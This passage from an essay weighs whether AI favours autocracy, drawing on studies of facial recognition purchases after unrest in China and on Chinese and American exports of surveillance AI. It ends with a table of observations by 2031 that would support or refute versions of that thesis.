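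Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and in recent months the United States and China have each accused the other of stealing its models' abilities, according to The New Indian Express. If open models are catching up partly by copying closed ones, restricting access to the closed models would slow them down. But to keep an ability scarce for years, a government would also have to stop foreign companies from publishing weights, and the US government has no authority to stop DeepSeek from doing so.

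### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government can control the developers of AI lightly and still use their products to control its citizens. Facial recognition is much narrower than frontier AI, but police have used it long enough to leave records. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and facial recognition companies.

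Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district roughly the size of a large county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places prone to unrest might have been buying more anyway, so the economists also estimated the effect using unrest predicted from the weather, since storms and rain affect whether people gather. This estimate was larger.

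It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists therefore asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-standard-deviation rise in weather that favours protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise was:

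0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69

The technology therefore cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Combined with high-resolution cameras, it cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone had no effect. Purchases of facial recognition by hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, which suggests that police use was responsible. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in its simplest form it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also relies on news reports, so it overstates the effect if police with better technology also keep protests out of the news. However, the economists found similar results for types of unrest that censors treat differently.

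Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence for the fear that AI will let rulers depend on fewer people. The companies that sold it also benefited. In the two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and many were for commercial customers.

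Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, although they don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also note that democracies support innovation in similar ways, as the American military did with the internet. Their results support the weaker version of the thesis, that AI suits authoritarian government, but they aren't evidence that AI produces it, because the Party had ruled for more than sixty years before the study began.

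### Who buys surveillance AI?

If AI favours autocracy in general, the effect should also appear in countries that import it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Because some countries trade more than others, the study compares these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots.

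Relative to other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. The study does not show whether China offered better tools for repression, charged lower prices or asked fewer questions.

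Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI in times of unrest also saw their elections become less fair. The economists don't claim that the technology caused this. A government that wants more control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition, so the desire for control may be another example of Elster's third factor. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, and there were signs that elections also became less fair in countries that bought American surveillance AI.

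Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. With so few countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 11 percent of the time, even if the purchases made no difference.

The mature democracies are the best evidence against a strict reading. They averaged 18.2 deals to import surveillance systems from all countries, against 8.5 for the other countries, and those that bought from China during unrest showed no consistent decline in the quality of their elections. But the study's index measures only elections, so it would not show whether police secretly tracked protesters while the voting stayed fair. Its data also end in 2021, before governments could use a language model to read everyone's messages.

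### What to watch for

A test for frontier AI, like the one for plutonium, needs a deadline, and five years is long enough for several generations of models. The table is based on the assumption that governments accept similar risks and guard models that are about equally capable.

| Observation by the end of 2031 | Version of the thesis | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in a free country run models that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, under published rules and court review, without a catastrophe | Strict, about the government | Refutes it |
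| Every free country that tries this suffers a catastrophe, and an authoritarian country with equally capable models avoids one | Strict, about the government | Supports it |
| Open-weight models gain the same abilities, and software repairs and checks on DNA orders prevent a catastrophe | Strict, about the organisation: one authority must hold the models | Refutes it |
| Washington and Beijing take over their AI companies within months of each other, while governments outside the race leave theirs private | Strict, about the organisation | Little support, since rivalry would explain it better |
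| Governments require identity checks and keep users' data after an incident, courts approve, and the measures stay when the danger has passed | Growing pressure | Supports it |
| Models become more capable while governments narrow their controls, or courts strike them down, and developers carry on safely | Growing pressure | Refutes it |
| Democracies that use a lot of AI in policing lose more liberty than similar ones that use little, and the losses follow the purchases | Weaker, about the government | Supports it; equal losses in both groups would count against it |
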